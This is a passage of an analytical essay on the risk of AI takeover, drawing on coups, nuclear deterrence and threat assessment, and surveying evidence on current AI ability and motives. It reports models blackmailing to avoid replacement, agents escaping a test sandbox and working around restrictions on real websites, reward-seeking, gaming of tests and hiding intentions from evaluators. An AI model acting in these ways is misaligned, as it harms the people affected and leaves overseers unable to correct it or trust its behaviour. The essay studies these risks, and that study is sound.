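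ChaosGPT had an aim that called for taking over the world, but the experiment was harmless because ChaosGPT had nothing like the ability to do so. Its user gave it that aim, so it wasn't misaligned with that person, and making it more faithful to its user's wishes would only have made it more dangerous. To the extent that any safeguard worked, it was the other agent's refusal.

According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service. The agent that refused to help also ran on GPT-3.5, so two copies of much the same model apparently behaved in opposite ways because they had different instructions. OpenAI could have ended the experiment by closing the user's account. Developers who publish a model's weights give up that control, and they now publish models far more capable than GPT-3.5. Anyone with suitable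 hardware can run one of these models without permission or retrain it to refuse less.

Only a tiny share of people would want to use AI to ruin the world, but that may be enough. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Nearly everyone would choose not to use one, but a few people would do so out of hatred, for revenge or extortion, because of delusions, or just to see what happened. Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilisation even if it greatly harmed them the *apocalyptic residual*. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide.

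The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other. Bostrom considers this an open question. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way.

Bostrom's reasoning about the easy bomb applies the argument from numbers to people instead of AI systems. The assumption of independence is more reasonable here, because eight billion people differ far more than copies of a model do. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people in the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%, because the number of willing people that a disaster would require is uncertain by several powers of ten. Halving a small *q* in the formula for AI can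 also have little effect. With 500 independent systems, reducing *q* from 1% to 0.5% lowers the chance of an attempt only from 99% to 92%.

This argument is stronger for destruction than for takeover. Bostrom counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15% of the world's population dies, or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade. An AI could help someone cause that without gaining control of anything. An AI takeover, as opposed to a human one, would require the person to tell the AI to take power for itself, as ChaosGPT's user arguably did, or the AI to keep the power it had won for that person.

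### Able systems face able opponents

The main objection to the argument from numbers is that a system's chance of success depends partly on what the other systems do. If 500 equally able systems all resist one another, it is hard to see how one could beat the other 499. In that case, perhaps none of them could take over, however formidable each would be on its own.

Resistance matters even if it doesn't prevent every attempt. If each attempt independently has a chance *s* of succeeding, the chance that at least one system both tries and succeeds is

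1 − (1 − *qs*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each of 500 systems has a 1% chance of attempting a takeover (*q*) and each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding (*s*), an attempt is 99% likely but a takeover is only about 5% likely. Strong opponents may also reduce *q*, since an AI has less reason to try when it is unlikely to succeed.

Research on armies supports this last point. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) models an army deciding whether to overthrow its own government. If it does, it will still have to defeat the country's foreign enemy, so a stronger enemy can make the army more loyal. An AI that turned against its developer might likewise have to fight other companies' AI alone. Outsiders also sometimes help stop coups. A coup attempt in Benin in late 2025 failed after regional security forces and the Nigerian air force intervened, according to ADF Magazine, which covers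 African security.

Other capable AI systems protect people only if they oppose the attempt, and Karnofsky assumed they would not. If many systems share the same bad motives, or would rather make a deal with each other than fight, having more of them gives people no extra protection.

The opponents must also get a chance to respond. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which whichever side struck first could destroy the other's nuclear weapons and survive largely unharmed. Each side might then attack out of fear that the other was about to, even if neither wanted a war. If AI made first strikes that effective, a world with many able systems could be more dangerous than a world with one, because each would have a new reason to act before the others. The strength of the objection therefore depends on the case that future technology won't favour attack in this way, and we don't know whether it will.

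### Armies that could seize power

Armies are a useful test because most could remove their own governments. In *The Man on Horseback*, Finer (1962) points out that armed forces are better organised than any civilian group, have great prestige and control the weapons. He therefore thinks the puzzle is why they ever obey. *On Horseback for How Much Longer?* (1994) observes that this reversed the usual unspoken assumption that obedience is normal and coups need explaining.

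Finer separates an army's *disposition* to intervene in politics, which includes its motives and mood, from its *opportunity* to do so. This is close to the distinction between motivation and ability, but opportunity is narrower than ability. An army may have the same tanks every year but a good opportunity to intervene only during a political crisis.

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 coup attempts in 94 states. They included only open and illegal attempts by the military or other members of the state elite to remove the chief executive, not plots or rumours. In 227 cases (49.7%), the plotters succeeded, meaning they held power for at least seven days. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which covers 1945 to early 2026, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. About half of the attempts succeeded on either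 count, so plotters don't wait until they are certain to win.

These figures can be compared with the argument from numbers. With about 150 states in an average year between 1950 and 2010, 457 coup attempts works out at roughly a 5% chance per state per year. If every state independently had that chance each year, an attempt somewhere would be almost certain in any given year, and most years did have one. But about nine in ten states would also have had at least one attempt over the period, and only about half did.

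The reason is that *q* varies enormously from one country to another. Finer had noticed that armies tend to intervene repeatedly in the same countries. The strength of the army doesn't explain the pattern, because Europe has some of the world's most powerful armed forces but accounted for only 12 of the 457 attempts. For generations, some armies have evidently been able to seize power and have never tried.

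*q* can also change over time. Powell and Thyne found that coup attempts became less frequent after the mid-1960s, though armies remained well able to carry them out. This decline isn't secure. ADF Magazine reports military takeovers in 11 countries since 2020, and Powell and Thyne have tentatively added to their data an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026.

The record of coups shows that an institution can have the power to take over a country and still be unlikely to do it. That is encouraging about how an individual AI might behave, but less so about a whole population of AI systems. A coup in one country usually leaves the others alone, and people may later restore civilian government. A successful AI takeover would by definition be permanent and worldwide, so one disloyal system could be enough, even if all the others were as unlikely to seize power as the Swiss army is.

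Keeping an army loyal also differs in important ways from keeping AI systems loyal. *Right or Wrong?* (Feaver, 2025) describes the central problem of civil–military relations as having armed forces strong enough to protect the state but obedient enough not to threaten it. States have had centuries to work on this problem, and their soldiers grow up in the societies they serve. A general planning a coup also has to trust many other people not to reveal the plan, a difficulty that copies of a disloyal AI might not have.

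### Nuclear weapons since 1945

No one has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, which is a much better record, though it involves far fewer actors. Bostrom counts only nine states that have them. The United States and the Soviet Union built as many as 70,000 warheads and went through several dangerous crises without firing any at each other.

Eighty years of restraint isn't enough to rule out a rate of nuclear use that would make eventual use almost certain. States have had nuclear weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 years. If each state had a 0.6% chance of using one in any given year, independently of the others, there would still be about a 5% chance of getting through 500 state-years without a single use. But with nine such states, the chance of at least one use in the next century would be over 99%. The true risk could be far lower, and there are good reasons to think it is.

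Bostrom reports that scholars disagree about how close the Cold War came to nuclear war, and that some think avoiding it took a good deal of luck. Deterrence became stronger over time. Before the mid-1960s, American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. Once both sides had weapons that could survive an attack, especially on submarines, neither could expect to strike first and escape retaliation.

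The nuclear case therefore supports the objection that capable opponents restrain one another, at least when each can survive a first strike. It doesn't show whether a state would hold back if it could win safely. The closest example is the American monopoly from 1945 to 1949. The United States did not use the bomb again in those years, but it had already used it twice against an enemy that had no nuclear weapons.

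Which human case AI will resemble depends partly on who controls the systems that could succeed. Bostrom observes that a weapon held by a few powerful actors is alarming when ordinary motives, such as the fear of being attacked first, favour using it, but not very alarming if only one in a million such actors would use it. If a few companies or governments develop dangerously capable AI and guard it well, the risk will depend mostly on the incentives facing those systems and their owners. If anyone can download AI that powerful, the risk will depend much more on the least scrupulous users and on whether the rest of the world can stop them.

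## What threat assessment infers from capabilities when intentions are hidden

Governments have long had to judge how dangerous rivals were from their weapons, without knowing their plans. People judging a highly capable AI would face much the same problem, since a system that wanted power would have reason to hide that goal. Military and intelligence analysts have argued for over a century about how much to infer from capabilities alone, and in 2026 several groups applied their methods to AI.

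### Singer's formula

Defence analysts commonly say that threat equals capability times intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces this to a 1958 paper by J. David Singer, a political scientist writing about Cold War disarmament. His version was:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Because the formula multiplies capability by intent, the perceived threat disappears if either is zero. Singer wanted to reduce capability by having states hand their weapons over to the United Nations. Greenhough notes that intent changed instead, when the Soviet Union collapsed. Most of its missiles were still there, so the threat could return as soon as relations soured.

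A capability or intent close to zero is harder to interpret. Suppose we score a threat by multiplying capability by intent, each rated from 0 to 1. A rival with a capability of 0.9 and an intent of 0.01 scores 0.009, as does one with a capability of 0.01 and an intent of 0.9. If the strong rival's intent rises to 0.5, its score rises fiftyfold, to 0.45. The weak rival's score can't exceed 0.01, however hostile it becomes. Misjudging a rival's intent therefore matters more when the rival is more capable.

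The popular version of the formula drops the words "perceived" and "estimated", so it is easy to forget that a low score might only mean the observer is wrong. An estimate of zero intent is especially risky because it cancels any amount of capability, so it needs very good evidence when the rival is strong.

### The case for planning against capabilities

Intentions can change much faster than armed forces. A battleship took years to build, but a new government could reverse its predecessor's foreign policy in weeks. A country that waited for clear signs of hostility might not have time to prepare. Intentions are also easier to fake, since a government planning an attack has good reason to sound friendly.

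Germany before the First World War is the classic example. It decided in 1897 to build a battle fleet, and ten years later British officials were still arguing about why. In *Memorandum on the Present State of British Relations with France and Germany*, Eyre Crowe (1907) gave the foreign secretary two theories. Germany might be deliberately trying to dominate Europe and the seas, or it might just be a rising power looking for trade and influence wherever it could.

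Crowe thought Britain didn't have to choose between these theories. A strong navy would be useful to Germany under either one, so building it didn't reveal which was true. This reasoning is close to instrumental convergence. He added that unplanned expansion could become planned at any stage, and that Germany would be just as dangerous if it had drifted into dominance as if it had schemed for it.

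But even Crowe didn't rely on capability alone. The introduction on the website Classics of Strategy treats German behaviour as the memorandum's main subject. Crowe compared that behaviour to the conduct of "a professional blackmailer" and wanted Britain to stop making concessions.

Thomas Sanderson, who had recently retired as the Foreign Office's senior official, wrote a rebuttal suggesting that the British Empire must look to foreigners like a giant with gouty fingers and toes stretched across the globe, who screamed whenever anyone came near. *War and Misperception* (Jervis 1988) concludes that we still can't be sure whether the view that guided British policy was correct. The war of 1914 doesn't settle it, because British firmness could have been a sensible response to an aggressor or could have helped corner a country with no plan for conquest.

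Crowe's argument gives Britain a strong reason to keep a powerful fleet, which it would want under either theory. It is a weaker guide to dealing with Germany, because a concession that satisfies a rising power might encourage an aggressor, so Britain needed to know which theory was true before deciding whether to make one.

### How worst-case assumptions go wrong

Planning against capabilities usually means assuming the worst about intentions, and that assumption can help create the hostility it expects. This is the *security dilemma*, a term associated with Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Stigler explains in *The Danger of False Peril* (2016) that one state arms to defend itself, and a second sees this as preparation for an attack and arms too. The first then takes this response as proof that the second was hostile all along. Few weapons are purely defensive. Even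 President Reagan's planned missile shield worried the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who feared it would let the United States strike first and block Soviet retaliation.

Leaders often make the problem worse. Jervis observes in *Deterrence and Perception* that they know other states' intentions are hard to read but generally believe their own are obvious, so they rarely try to see their own actions as a rival would.

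Stigler calls the question of whether a rival will act "half the threat equation" and thinks officials neglect it. Experts have predicted disaster in Korea for decades, but there has been no large-scale war there since 1953. During the Cuban missile crisis, when the Soviet Union had 3,322 warheads, Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even. Stigler argues that Kennedy was probably wrong to run such a risk, because the United States later lived with about 45,000 Soviet warheads. But surviving the larger arsenal doesn't show that it was safe to live with, and the same caution applies to the nuclear record as a whole.

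Governments also cannot solve the problem by assuming that other states mean well. Jervis notes that both overestimates and underestimates of hostility have led to war. The politicians who tried to appease Hitler misread him. If Britain and France had understood his intentions, they would have fought earlier, when they could have won more easily.

Jervis also gives reasons to think that capabilities are harder to judge than the argument for relying on them assumes. Guns are easy to count, but no one can predict from their number who would win a war. Every country that entered the First World War expected it to be short. Before the Second, few people foresaw the fall of France, and many greatly overestimated what bombing could do. The historian Ernest May even argued that before 1914 governments had judged their adversaries' intentions more accurately than their capabilities.

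States respond to more than power. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt set out his *balance-of-threat* theory, which holds that states ally against whichever state seems most threatening. That depends on its overall power, how close it is, how well suited its forces are to attack, and how aggressive it appears. The theory explains why Western Europe sided with the United States, the stronger superpower, in the Cold War. The Soviet Union was closer and looked more aggressive. If Western European governments had opposed the strongest state, they would have lost their most useful ally. Someone who treated every capable AI as an enemy would similarly have to give up using one to guard against another.

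### How leaders and intelligence services judge intentions

In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo tested three accounts of how governments work out what their adversaries want:

- **Capabilities.** Observers look at whether the adversary is building up its forces or cutting them.
- **Behaviour.** Observers look at actions that are costly to take, such as withdrawing from a foreign war or signing a binding treaty. A friendly speech is no help, because a hostile state could give it just as easily.
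- **Selective attention.** Observers look at whatever their own habits and expectations make convincing.

Evidence of a state's intentions can conflict. In the late 1970s, the Soviet Union was expanding its forces. It signed a treaty limiting its nuclear forces in June 1979 and invaded Afghanistan that December. An American official could have found support in these actions for almost any view of Soviet aims.

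Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 documents on three cases: British views of Nazi Germany, and American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and during Reagan's second term. The evidence best fitted the theory of selective attention. Political leaders relied on their own theories and on vivid information, especially their impressions from meeting the other side. Neville Chamberlain came away from his first meeting with Hitler believing that Hitler would keep his word. Intelligence services relied mainly on military capabilities, which they had spent years learning to track.

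Yarhi-Milo didn't try to establish who was right, but her findings suggest that intelligence services focus on capabilities partly out of professional habit. Analysts trained to count missiles tend to rely on those counts even when the question is about intentions. The same could easily happen with AI, because a benchmark score is much easier to produce than an estimate of motives. Chatbots also provide plenty of the kind of vivid, misleading evidence Chamberlain had, since a pleasant conversation with one reveals very little about what it would do with real power.

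### Leaving intent out of the assessment

Some people who want to apply the methods of intelligence analysis to AI would judge the threat by capability alone. They argue that AI intent is too ambiguous to estimate, because a model's behaviour depends heavily on context and researchers have trained models with hidden behaviours that survived safety training. They would treat benchmark results as strategic intelligence and have governments decide in advance how to respond when AI reaches particular levels of ability.

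This argument has the same strength as Crowe's, since a government can require better security for every model above a certain level of capability without determining any model's intent. But in Singer's terms, the method effectively sets intent at its maximum. Two equally capable models therefore always get the same score, even if one is far more trustworthy, and a developer would get no credit for improving a model's motives.

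The premise that AI intent can't be mapped also seems too strong. Behaviour that varies with context is harder to summarise, but researchers can still measure it in many contexts and look for patterns. Capability is also hard to measure. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills. Even if it does its best, its score on a programming benchmark doesn't show whether it could overpower anyone.

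### Watching for warning signs

Another approach is to watch what AI systems do. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a February report from the Institute for Security and Technology, borrows a method called *indications and warning*. American intelligence agencies developed it after the Second World War to spot preparations for an attack, such as troop movements. An *indicator* is something to watch for, such as an AI resisting shutdown, and an *indication* is evidence that it has happened.

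Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, competently pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, and gradually losing good behaviour during use. They combine the evidence into a warning level.

| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
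| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same behaviour |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across different real uses, or two or more indicators together in one system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, with measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have fundamentally failed and people can't correct the problem |

They take no position on the current level, but they report that all seven indicators have already appeared, in deployed systems as well as in experiments, which by their own criteria means at least level 2. The criteria also overlap. A model that both lied and resisted shutdown in a single laboratory test could count as level 1 or level 3.

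A bigger limitation is that the indicators mostly concern propensity. A weak chatbot that often deceived people could raise the warning level, while a system able to overpower humanity would leave it at 0 if it had always behaved well. Judging by capability alone has the opposite problem. The top levels do partly reflect ability, since a system has to be fairly capable to defeat its controls, but by then the warning may come too late. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that systems might already be in wide use by level 4, and that AI can act faster than people can respond. An AI's preparations might also be much harder to see than those of an invading army, which has to move fuel and soldiers, often for weeks and in view of satellites.

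### When the factors affect one another

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a May report funded by the Future of Life Institute, keeps both capability and intent. It gives Singer's formula in its popular form and places it inside a larger one:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Vaccination made people less vulnerable to polio and slowed its spread, so the risk fell enormously even though the virus still exists.

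The Federation of American Scientists warns that these three factors aren't always independent, and treats the formula as a rule of thumb. Suppose threat is 0.5, vulnerability is 0.4 and the consequence is 100 deaths. The risk is then 20. Defences that halve vulnerability would reduce the risk to 10 if threat stayed the same. But if attackers respond by trying harder, and threat rises to 0.8, the risk falls only to 16.

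That warning is about the larger formula, but it also applies to intent and capability, because better odds of success can give an AI more reason to try. The federation adds that with AI the line between threat and vulnerability may blur. For example, weak oversight of a powerful AI could let the AI itself become a threat. The federation also says that greater capability doesn't automatically produce harmful intent, so neither term should replace the other.

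The security dilemma also arises among the states that own the AI. Outsiders can't easily tell how good a rival's military AI is, or verify a promise that humans approve its decisions. The federation expects that in a crisis, governments might escalate because they fear what a rival's AI can do, even if it works badly.

### How an AI differs from a rival state

Crowe could influence German policy only from outside, whereas AI developers build both the abilities and the motives of their systems. They can retrain a model that behaves badly or delay making it more capable. Threat assessments concentrate on capabilities partly because nobody can control an adversary's intentions. That reason is weaker for AI, but it still applies because training can produce motives nobody chose. Developers also have a commercial interest in finding that their own product is safe, which is a good reason to let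 outsiders check.

Threat assessment also depends on how quickly capabilities and intentions can change. Germany needed years to build a fleet, so Britain could count its battleships and still have time to respond. An AI company can release a more capable model within months, and a user can change what a model is trying to do with a single instruction, so assessors get much less warning of a change in either capability or intent.

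Unlike diplomats, AI developers can run the same test thousands of times. Jervis points out that when a statesman says another country is probably aggressive, one case can't show whether the estimate was sound. He also distinguishes misreading a state's motives from misreading its situation, and notes that officials usually blame the motives when a state does something unwelcome. An AI developer can change the situation and see whether the behavior changes, as Ozer and Nti did when they clarified their instructions and the cheating stopped.

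Repeated testing is less useful if the model recognises the tests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is hostile, a trustworthy model passes every test, and a hostile one passes only when it recognises the test. The table shows the chance that a model that passes is hostile.

| How often a hostile model recognises a test | After one pass | After ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | Almost 0% |
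| 90% | 9% | 4% |
| Always | 10% | 10% |

The last column assumes that the model has an independent chance of recognising each test. If all ten tests share the same giveaway, passing all of them may be hardly more reassuring than passing one. A model that always recognises tests can easily behave well in them whatever its intentions, so its good behaviour provides no more evidence than a hostile government's friendly speeches. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues therefore want developers to keep monitoring systems after release. That would help if a hostile model revealed its intentions in ordinary use, but not if it was waiting for an opportunity that hadn't yet come.

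The most important difference may be that developers can look inside the system, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out. Researchers can record everything that happens in a neural network as it produces an answer. If they could reliably read its aims from those records, a hostile model couldn't reassure them just by behaving well. For now they can do this only in part. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues explain that networks spread many overlapping concepts across the same artificial neurons, and can contain concepts that developers never intended and can't easily detect.

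The weight to give capability therefore depends on how good the evidence about motives is. If a developer can vary the tests, hide them well and confirm the results by examining the model's internals, it would be wasteful to treat the model as if nothing were known about its intentions. If the developer can't tell whether the model recognised the tests, capability is the safer basis for deciding on precautions. Unlike Crowe, the developer can also hold off on making the system more powerful until the evidence improves.

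## What tests and incidents show about ability and motivation in current AI

No test measures whether AI could take over the world. Researchers can measure only some of the skills a takeover would need, such as finishing long projects and breaking into computers, usually without the opposition a real attempt would meet. Motives are even harder to measure.

### Evidence about ability

The best-known measure of how much AI can do by itself is the *time horizon*, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks for new models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, records how long people take over a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same ones. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The standard calculation assumes that success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

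chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1 and the horizon is 40 hours, the model completes 80% of ten-hour tasks, 50% of 40-hour tasks and 9% of 400-hour tasks.

In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al. 2026), which added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. That is roughly tenfold growth a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a doubling time of seven months, averaged over the years since 2019, which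 is a little over threefold growth a year.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can reflect different gains in skill. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. For tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose with task length. A model therefore needed much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This explains some of the early growth in time horizons, but recent growth is harder to explain this way because, outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes, in a straight line with the logarithm of human time.

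Models did much worse on the new tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But even with weak judgment, AI can still speed up research that people direct. The same article mentions a heavily redacted METR study from earlier that month, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

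*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on a broader range of work than software, using 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the same brief and files as the professional did, and trained evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

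This is a large change in thirteen months, and it weakens any argument that AI is good only at exam questions. But the index falls short of testing whether an AI could take over, because it leaves out projects that require dealing with people, doing manual work or waiting to see whether something worked. An AI trying to hold power would have to do all three. Holding down a job also seems harder than finishing one project. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

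Hacking skill bears more directly on takeover, since an AI might use it to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, and reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). So developers can limit a dangerous skill to some extent, but in this case general progress raised the score far more than removing the material lowered it. Moonshot has since published the model's weights.

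Test scores don't show whether a model could do the same against real defences, but an incident in July 2026 provides some evidence. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent got out of a supposedly isolated cybersecurity test and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had relaxed some usual restrictions to see what its models could do, so the incident is better evidence about ability than about how the models behave in normal use. It doesn't show that they could have kept control of anything once people responded.

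### Evidence about motivation

The most famous experiment on motives is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025). The researchers placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, gave them harmless business goals, and let them read sensitive information and send emails on their own. They then told a model that the company would soon replace it, gave the company a new direction that conflicted with the model's goal, or did both. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes a scene from an earlier Anthropic document in which the emails also reveal that the engineer in charge of the replacement is having an affair.

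In the main blackmail test, which combined a threat of replacement with a conflict over goals, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Without either pressure, models almost never did. The experiment bears on the motivation premise because the models chose to harm someone without being instructed to, and their choice depended on what they stood to lose.

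The percentages are a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use. The highlights in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment* report that models acted against their employers when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. A real employee would usually have other options, and would rarely find the boss's secret in the same inbox as the notice of dismissal. A model trained on thousands of thrillers may have been continuing the story it was given. That would hardly excuse the behaviour if the emails were real, but it would make the behaviour weaker evidence of the model's motives in other situations.

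Another line of research examines whether a model is trying to please its grader or to do what its developers intended. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that both kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, researchers have to make what the grader rewards conflict with what the developers intended.

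Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, did this by changing what models believed. They took two copies of the same model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. For one copy, these documents implied that graders reward a certain style of Python code while users or developers prefer a different style. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The *grader gap* is the difference between how often the two copies use the first style:

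grader gap = rate when the grader prefers it − rate when the other party prefers it

If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points, and the model sides with the grader. The gap would be negative if the model sided with the developers and zero if it ignored both.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed small. The effect extended beyond coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. What the model thought the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise far more in the late version than in the early one.

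To check the method, they also tried it on models with known habits. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained one open model to game its tests, and that model's gap was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified version. The difference is good evidence that the measurement works. The unmodified version's 33 points is also a noticeable lean towards the grader.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. One replication on a different model doesn't refute the finding about o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

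Højmark and colleagues deliberately leave open why a model would seek reward. It might value high scores for their own sake, or use them to protect another aim, for instance by avoiding changes to itself. On the motivation premise, the second possibility is much more worrying, because such a model would have a reason to behave well only until it no longer needed good scores.

### How training strengthens or changes a motive

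In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, published a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common in training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) calls it *Trait Selection Decomposition*. A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, and its arithmetic makes the basic idea easy to see:

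change in average trait = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward + transmission

The first term, selection, is positive if attempts that show the trait tend to earn more reward. The transmission term covers changes in the trait that happen for other reasons.

Suppose a model thinks about its grader in half of its attempts at a task. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time, and the others succeed 40% of the time. The covariance is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, so selection raises the share of attempts that involve thinking about the grader by 10 points, to 60%. The calculation is the same whether thinking about the grader helps or just tends to occur in attempts that succeed for other reasons. A trait can therefore spread without increasing reward, which is what "hitchhiking" in the title refers to.

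*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tested the equation on features inside a model during 20 steps of training on school mathematics problems. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it became more or less common, though not with exactly how much. The equation accurately described these changes, but forecasting a dangerous motive would still require knowing which traits will correlate with reward.

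Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training should favour strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose a developer has enough computing for 100 rounds of practice. In a single environment, a shortcut that works only there can be practised in all 100 rounds. Across 100 environments, each local shortcut can be practised only once, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards can still be practised in every round. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety can similarly make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

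Developers use varied training because they want generally capable models, so this would be another way for ability and motivation to rise together. But varied training favours any trait that is rewarded throughout, so it would also help spread honest effort to do what people want if graders reliably rewarded it.

Some evidence also suggests that developers can improve models' motives on purpose. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. When a separate test put the models themselves in fictional dilemmas, their rate of misbehaviour fell to about zero, even though advising someone on a dilemma is quite different from facing one. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should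 act and why.

For comparison, Kutasov and colleagues trained models directly on cases like those in the test, which improved scores on the test but not on separate audits. This contrast is what one would expect if practice on particular cases teaches a model to do well on the test, while practice in explaining reasons has a more general effect. One reason for caution is that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

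### A wish for power or persistence at a task

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*). In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

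In July, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The police system marked it as spam, so no harm seems to have followed. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip is evidence about propensity, and the delay is relevant to ability because AI is more likely to succeed at something if nobody notices for two months.

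These incidents look much more like persistence at a task than a wish for power. A system that wanted power would have reason to take more access than its task required, keep that access afterwards, and do so across unrelated tasks. Working around a restriction to finish a task doesn't require any of that. Brinsa reads the Hugging Face incident the same way, noting that the models were taking part in a test of their hacking skills and had not developed a political agenda.

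According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current models routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing programs that contain the expected answers or playing down problems in their work. The essay finds that misbehaviour increasingly resembles *fitness-seeking*, its term for motives centred on doing well in training and evaluations, though the behaviour is still somewhat incoherent. A model that cares only about its current score would have little reason to seize power.

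The blackmail experiment is the best evidence that current AI may have motives beyond finishing its task. Some models resorted to blackmail even when the researchers said that the replacement would pursue the same goal, so wanting to finish the task can't fully explain the blackmail. It seems more likely that the models were attached to continuing to operate, or were imitating that attachment from fiction. Either motive would outlast a task and give an AI something to gain from power.

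Persistence can also be harmful. Soares worried that an AI skilled at getting past obstacles would treat people as obstacles, and a model that works around a restriction instead of stopping is a mild example. The risk of takeover, though, depends heavily on how far ahead a model's goals extend, which METR's time horizon doesn't measure. If models have no goals beyond the task at hand, the damage from misbehaviour will probably come from how they do their work, and would grow as people give them more important work.

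### Fewer violations and more suspicion

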